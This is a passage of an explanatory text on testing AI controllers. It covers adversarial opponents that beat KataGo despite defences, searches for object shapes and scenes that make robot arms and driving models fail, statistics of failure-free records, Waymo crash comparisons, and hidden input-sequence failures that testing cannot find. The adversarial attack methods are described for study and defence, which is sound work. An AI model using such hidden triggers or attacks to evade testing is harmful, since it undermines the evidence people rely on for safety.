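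Defending against the strategy proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training. The researchers also trained a version in nine rounds, alternating between a new opponent and a repaired program, and built a version with a different type of network. They then trained fresh opponents:

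| Defended program | Search steps per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The first row shows a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The other rows show variants of the ring attack, which also beat the program with the different type of network. The variants look much alike to a human and are equally easy for a human to counter.

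The defences largely stopped the attacks used in training. KataGo with the added examples never lost to the original ring opponent, and the program from the nine rounds rarely lost to the earlier opponents. A developer who tested these programs only against known attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved. Training the opponent that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat.

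Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had successfully trained opponents against simulated robots, although few people would spend weeks training one for a laundry robot. KataGo should also have been unusually hard to beat this way, because it had far more practice against opponents than a robot gets, and the rules of Go allow only a limited number of moves.

### Searches on robot arms and cars

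In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that a robot arm cannot handle. Their program bends a digital model of an object by moving a few points on its surface while holding others in place. It tests each bent shape in simulation from many starting positions. It then keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, changes them slightly and tests them again, repeating the process.

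The guided search changed the shapes of 22 household objects and lowered a grasping controller's success by 76% on average, relative to the original shapes. When the program bent the objects at random, with the same choice of movable points, success still fell by 65%. The guided search found shapes that were harder to grasp, and found them sooner, but random bending was also enough to make this controller fail much more often.

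The researchers then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them on real arms, with 40 trials for each plug and 20 for each of the other objects:

| Task and object | Original shape | Shape found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a plug, shape 1 | 90% | 22.5% |
| Insert a plug, shape 2 | 90% | 55% |
| Grasp a mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Grasp a screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

For the two plugs, the simulation had predicted success rates of 25% and 45%. After further training in simulation on one of these shapes, the controller succeeded with that shape in 90% or 82.5% of real trials, depending on the shape. Each test used the same shape as the further training, so these results do not show that the controller can handle other unusual plugs.

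Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, searched for scenes in which vision-language-action models fail to pick up one of seven objects in simulation. They had only pass/fail results, but failures were common enough to learn from. After each trial, their program updates a set of decision trees that predict which scenes will fail. One version then sorts a batch of random scenes by how much they differ from earlier ones, and runs the first that the trees expect to fail. The table gives the share of failures in 200 trials, averaged over ten searches, for the best version in each case:

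| Model | Random scenes | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |

Choosing scenes only for their variety did hardly better than choosing at random, so most of the gain came from predicting failures. Kanwal and colleagues describe the result for GR00T N1.6 as a drop in its success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. This is misleading, because the controller stayed the same and the program chose harder scenes. The gain is also modest, at about 131 failures in 200 trials compared with 71 for random testing. The experiment does not show how well the search would find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 scenes.

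Failures found for one controller may be of limited use for another. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generated dangerous traffic scenes for each of two driving controllers, then trained each controller further on its own scenes. On a simulated test of emergencies, the collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. When they trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive instead, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points rather than 18.3. A developer who replaces a controller should therefore run a new search as well as replaying the old failures.

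### What a search can prove

Like any single trial, a reproduced failure can disprove a claim that the controller never fails in that way, but it cannot show how often the controller will fail. The searches above found so many failures because a program was looking for them, so the share of runs that failed cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in everyday use.

The tester should also rerun each scene that produced a failure before blaming the scene. Suppose a controller uses random numbers and fails in 5% of trials wherever the objects are. A search that runs 1,000 scenes once each will report about 50 failures, although no scene is worse than any other. If the tester then runs each of those 50 scenes another 20 times, the robot will fail about once in 20 runs of each scene, the same 5% rate, which shows that the scenes were not the cause.

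A search that finds no failures within its budget doesn't prove that the controller has none. A failure may depend on a setting that the search program couldn't change, or the search may have got stuck on near misses.

A search that finds no failures is better evidence if the same search can find known failures. Testers can run it on an older controller with a known fault, or plant a fault in a copy of the new one. If the search misses that fault, finding no others means little. A report should also state which settings the search program could vary, over what ranges, and how many runs it used.

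### Are the failures realistic?

Developers often object that a search produces situations that would never happen. They may be right if the simulator allows something impossible, such as a plug sinking into the solid material of its socket, or if the situation is possible but extremely rare. The situation may also be one that no controller could have coped with, such as a pedestrian appearing half a metre in front of a fast car.

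Researchers can restrict the search to make such cases less likely. When Goel and colleagues set a stricter limit on how far an object's surface could move, grasping success still fell by 58%. *SaFeR* (2026) lets other cars behave dangerously only in ways that a model of human driving considers likely. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) generates realistic starting positions for the cars and counts collisions that are the tested car's fault. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to write driving scenarios. Almost 91% of these ended in a collision, and the researchers also assessed how many the car could have avoided.

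A strict limit on how unlikely a test situation may be can exclude real dangers. Under a model of ordinary driving, a car going the wrong way down a motorway may be too unlikely to include, but some drivers do this. A rare situation can also matter a great deal if the harm is serious or if thousands of robots are in use.

The most direct answer to the objection is to build the situation and run the real robot in it. Testers can

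- draw a random sample of the failures found, so that they do not build only the most convincing ones;
- pair each with an ordinary scene that differs only in the suspected cause, such as a normal plug;
- run both scenes several times in random order, with props in place of people;
- count how many of the sampled failures occur on the real robot.

All four printed shapes caused trouble on real arms, but four are too few to estimate what share of the shapes found in simulation would do so. Goel and colleagues also warn that results may carry over less well for other tasks and objects.

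Finally, the testers can change each confirmed scene slightly to see whether the robot still fails. If it fails only when a cup stands within 1 mm of a certain point, its owner may never see the failure. The failure is much more likely to happen in a kitchen if the robot still fails after the testers move the cup by 5 cm, swap it for another cup and dim the light.

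## What a record without failures proves

Suppose a search finds no way to make a robot break a glass, and the robot then loads one glass in each of 50 randomly chosen kitchens without breaking any. It may still break glasses regularly. A robot that breaks one glass in 50 on average has a 36% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure, since 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p and no trial affects another, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a record becomes. The upper 95% bound is the p at which its probability falls to 5%:

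p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Trials, all without failure | Exact upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

These bounds are slightly lower than those from the intervals for ordinary success rates, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Here the whole 5% is at the upper end, because nobody needs a lower bound on the failure rate after a record without failures.

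The rule also works for time or distance. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in time t is e^(−λt), which gives an upper bound of 3/t on λ. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026) reports that Singapore's self-driving vehicles covered 189,300 km in nine months without an accident that injured or killed anyone. This record is compatible with a rate of up to one such accident every 63,000 km. Human drivers in the American cities discussed below have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, which gives them a 64% chance of covering the Singapore distance without one. The record therefore rules out a very dangerous system, but it can't show that the vehicles are safer than human drivers. At least some of the vehicles also carried a safety operator who could brake.

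### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Some safety-critical systems are required to fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is reasonable for a large fleet, because 10,000 machines that each run 3,000 hours a year accumulate 900 million hours in 30 years. At the maximum allowed rate, the fleet would have about one failure in that time.

By the rule of three, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a machine fails less than once per billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers whether such long tests can be avoided. One candidate was a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the times between failures as programmers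 repair successive faults, then extrapolates. Butler and Finelli found that these models also need excessive testing.

Redundancy was another proposed way to shorten testing. Suppose two separately written programs each fail in one trial out of 10,000, and an accident happens only if both fail at once. If their failures are independent, this happens once in 100 million trials. But if 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, it happens once in a million. A tester would have to run the pair about 300 million times to show that joint failures are as rare as independence implies, as many times as for a single program with the same target. Butler and Finelli therefore rejected assuming independence as a way to avoid this testing. The assumption would be especially risky for two learned controllers trained on the same demonstrations, because neither has been trained on the situations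 those demonstrations leave out.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If all values of λ are equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

When s = t, this probability is one half, so a machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To justify claiming a billion hours without failure after a test of a thousand, a tester must have had strong reasons to believe the claim before the test began. Those reasons might come from a proof or a very simple design, but the thousand hours add little to them.

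Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

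Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

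Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. A count of N random events has a standard deviation of about √N, so measuring the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires 1.96/√N = 0.2, or N = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. But City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece, counts two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars in the first 220 million miles. Neither of the two people killed was riding in the Waymo. That count gives a 95% interval of 0.11 to 3.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The human figure of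 1.09, which counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, lies well inside that interval. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

Less severe crashes happen more often, so researchers can compare them sooner, but they first have to decide what counts as a crash. American rules have required robotaxi companies to report even slight contact, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months. In about 41% of the collisions Waymo has analysed, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps to the police, so comparing the raw total with police statistics would be unfair.

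Waymo's comparison focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and leaves out minor damage. Its researchers calculate the human baseline from police records and mileage in the areas where its cars operate, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the cars drive most, and raise the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people do not report.

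The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, used a different method in an independent study. Its researchers read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that they kept only 22% of 736 crashes. Only 64 of these involved a Waymo without a driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

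| Source and driverless distance | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Crash that people would usually report | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

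Chance cannot explain differences this large. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the baseline rate. With so few crashes, Waymo's rate is imprecise, but the top of its 95% interval is 0.032 per million miles. Even at that rate, the baseline would have to be more than six times too high to remove the advantage.

The correction for unreported injuries does not change the comparison much either. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

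The results for single cities are less consistent, so a single percentage for "safety" would hide differences. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and years, and Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood may also have raised its baseline.

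It would also hide differences between types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the baseline predicts 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 predicted, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares each crash type's share of total crashes. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes overall, their share falls too. These shares can show a fleet's relative strengths without mileage data, but they would be the same if the fleet crashed ten times as often in every category.

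### Which human should a robotaxi beat?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or sleepy and people in old cars. Infobae reports the objection that comparing them with new, sensor-rich vehicles mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly counter this objection. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars caused 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall population of drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people in recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain only a little of the difference.

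Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Police records show which drivers in crashes had been drinking, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many miles people drive sober. Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive driver in its research on collision avoidance, but has no such baseline for its road record.

The sharpest dispute is over how robotaxis compare with professional drivers. In July 2026 a research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans published a report on what robotaxis would mean for New York. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, robotaxis may cause more serious crashes than the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. But the same report found that Waymo's cars have 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.15 for New York's for-hire vehicles.

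The claim about serious crashes depends on 3 crashes in 220 million Waymo miles, compared with 16 in 1.75 billion miles for the for-hire fleet. Waymo's rate is 1.5 times as high, but if the true rates were equal, there would still be a 36% chance that at least 3 of the 19 crashes involved a Waymo. The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that a single incident makes up a third of the evidence. Without it, the two rates would be practically identical, at 0.009 per million miles. One of the report's co-authors told Gothamist that claims about Waymo's safety are thin because its cars "just haven't driven enough". The same limitation applies to the report's own comparison of serious crashes between Waymo and New York's professional drivers.

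Waymo's human baseline of 0.21 is about 23 times the New York rate of 0.009. New York's slower traffic is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because its for-hire drivers' rate for all injury crashes is only about 40% lower than Waymo's baseline for those crashes. The two sources probably count different injuries as serious, so comparing a rate from one with a baseline from the other could be very misleading.

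Comparing crash rates can mislead if they use different units. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 makes the robotaxis look 1.8 times as bad as they are.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A city that expects robotaxis to replace private cars should compare them with its ordinary drivers, including those who drive drunk. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi needs a comparison with taxi drivers on the same streets, which would also require taxi crashes to be reported in the same way as robotaxi crashes.

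### Estimating rare failures with a model

Few robot developers can collect 271 million miles of experience. They can instead use a simulation that makes rare failures more frequent than they really are, then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference. Importance sampling is one such method.

The robot described earlier drops a pan in one trial out of 8,000, when three independent conditions coincide, among them a wet handle and somebody reaching across the table. Each has a probability of 0.05. The tester makes each condition occur in half of the simulated trials, so the robot drops the pan in one trial out of 8. Each of these failures then gets a weight, the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation:

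weight = (0.05/0.5)³ = 0.001

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of all failures divided by the number of trials. Here it averages 0.001/8, which is again 1 in 8,000. With 1,000 simulated trials, the estimate has a standard error of about 8% of the true value. Ordinary random sampling would need about 1.1 million trials to be as precise.

Splitting is useful when a failure develops in stages. Suppose a robot gets within 2 m of a person in one run out of 10, from there within 1 m in one case out of 10, and so on through five stages to a collision. The probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000. The tester starts 1,000 runs, saves the roughly 100 that reach the first stage, and starts 1,000 new runs from those saved moments with new random events. After five rounds, the tester multiplies the shares of runs that reached each next stage to estimate the probability of a collision.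 This takes 5,000 runs, some of them short, and gives a standard error of about 21% of the estimate if the restarts are nearly independent. Without splitting, the same precision would take over 2 million runs. The method doesn't help much if the failure comes without warning, because there are no intermediate stages to save.

Both methods depend on a correct model of how often situations occur. If handles are really wet in one trial out of five, the true failure rate in the pan example is four times higher, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The conditions may also be correlated. If people reach across the table in half of the trials with a wet handle, because both happen while somebody is busy cooking, the rate is ten times higher. A tester can measure how often common conditions occur in real kitchens, but the frequency of a rare combination, which affects the estimate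 most, is much harder to measure. The simulator must also correctly predict whether the robot drops the pan in those conditions.

### When a clean record stops counting

A bound from past trials applies to the controller that ran them, in conditions like theirs, so it may not hold after an update. Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes for each. The human baseline is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so to show from its own record alone that one release has fewer, a fleet would need about 14 million miles (3/0.21) without such a crash. For deaths it would need hundreds of millions of miles, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

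*Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and the current figure is 82%. Waymo's updates have therefore made little difference on average, although the cities and the method of comparison have also changed. A fault introduced by one update may still not show in the average. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregated safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual situations.

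A record can also lose its value when the surroundings change. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets, but by 2026 its robotaxis were also carrying passengers on freeways. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, reports that in November California barred them from its freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 vehicles after eleven incidents with closed lanes in less than six weeks. None of the incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a record of injuries alone would not have included them.

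A record is also weaker evidence when its trials are not independent. If 50 clean trials consist of five attempts in each of ten kitchens, and the kitchen alone determines the outcome, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5.8% to 26%. Fleets have this problem because every vehicle runs the same controller, so several vehicles in the same situation are likely to make the same mistake, where human drivers might make different ones. In one of the November incidents, three Waymos entered a construction zone.

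The other fault in the recall concerned memory. In May 2026 a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Passing cars then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the Waymo drove forward and hit another vehicle. The correct action depended on a signal the car could no longer detect. No number of successful trials at empty intersections would have revealed this fault, because none would have begun with the officer's signal.

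### A failure hidden in the history

Suppose a robot with four buttons works normally unless somebody presses one particular sequence of ten. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten presses. If the robot has a hand-written program, a reader can find the line that checks for the particular sequence. A tester who doesn't have the program and tries 10,000 random sequences has about a 1% chance of finding it.

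If the sequence only works immediately after a restart, the tester may need all 1,048,576 trials. At three minutes each, this takes about six years of nonstop testing. If it works at any time, the tester can overlap the sequences, since presses 2 to 11 form another sequence of ten. An arrangement called a de Bruijn sequence fits all of them into 1,048,585 presses, which take 12 days at one press a second. For a sequence of 20 presses, the same approach takes about 35,000 years.

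The rule of three still holds here. After 10,000 trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000, and the true rate is far below that as long as people press buttons at random. But the bound gives no protection against people who choose inputs to cause a failure, and someone who knows the button sequence that triggers it can make the robot fail every time.

The tester in this example at least knows that the sequence has ten steps. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, considered what happens without such knowledge in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. He proved that no finite experiment can single out such a machine if the number of its states is unknown:

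1. A tester applies as many sequences of inputs as they like, restarting the machine or using identical copies. The longest sequence has k inputs.
2. Somebody builds another machine that behaves exactly like the original for the first k inputs after a restart, and differently afterwards. It needs extra states to count the inputs.
3. Both machines produce the same outputs throughout the experiment, so the tester can't tell which one is on the table.

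A longer experiment doesn't help, because somebody can build a machine that counts further.

A tester can learn a machine's complete behaviour from a finite number of tests if the tester can restart the machine and knows that it has at most n states. Moore showed that if two states of an n-state machine ever lead to different outputs, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. Two n-state machines can be treated as one machine with 2n states, so 2n − 1 inputs are enough to tell them apart. It is therefore enough to try every sequence of that length, restarting the machine before each one. With four possible inputs, that means 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences for three states and 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, for ten.

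Every digital controller has a finite number of states, but the number is usually far too large to be useful. The four-legged robot described earlier has a memory of 256 numbers. Even if each could only be 0 or 1, the memory would have 2²⁵⁶ states, about 10⁷⁷. Experimenters have to assume more than a finite number of states to learn anything general about such a robot.

### Assumptions that let experiments generalise

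Developers can sometimes check how far back a controller's memory reaches without understanding its weights. For example, an engineer can read the program that feeds π0.7's network and confirm that its camera images go back at most about six seconds. However, π0.7 also receives a text with the current step of the task, and whatever writes that text may use older information. The kitchen also holds information about the past, since a cup that the robot pushed aside ten minutes ago is still there. Testers can look for effects of this older information by bringing the robot to the same scene after different histories and by including runs as long as those in normal use. They can't try every history, and a week of testing will miss a fault that takes a month to develop.

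A single camera frame contains about 600,000 numbers, so even a controller with limited memory has too many possible inputs to try. Experimenters therefore rely on smoothness, the assumption that similar situations lead to similar results. Suppose the smallest gap between a robot arm and a person's hand changes by at most 2 cm for each centimetre that the person moves along a 2 m table. A tester tries 21 positions, spaced 10 cm apart, and measures a gap of at least 30 cm at each. Every place where the person could stand is within 5 cm of a tested position, so the gap cannot fall below 20 cm.

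Verifiers can prove a limit on how quickly a small network's commands change with its inputs. The outcome can still change abruptly, since a 1 mm difference can decide on which side of a table leg a robot passes. The tester can check for abrupt changes by running extra trials at randomly chosen positions between the tested ones. If 20 such trials all turn out as the nearby results suggested, then with 95% confidence at most about 14% of the positions in between would turn out differently. A narrow region of failures could still lie among them. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of factors, reaching a million for six factors with ten values each.

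Both assumptions concern the controller and situations like those tested. To use the results next month, the owner must also assume that conditions stay the same. Testers can check whether conditions changed during the trials by comparing early trials with late ones, and the owner can keep checking while the robot works. For example, the robot can record how bright the kitchen is and how often it meets an object unlike those in the trials. If the share of dark kitchens rises from 5% to 30%, the old failure rate no longer applies, but the developer can recalculate it if there were enough trials in the dark. The recordings won't reveal changes in anything the robot doesn't measure. If a manufacturer makes its wine glasses thinner, they may look the same on camera, and the owner may learn of the change only when the robot breaks one.
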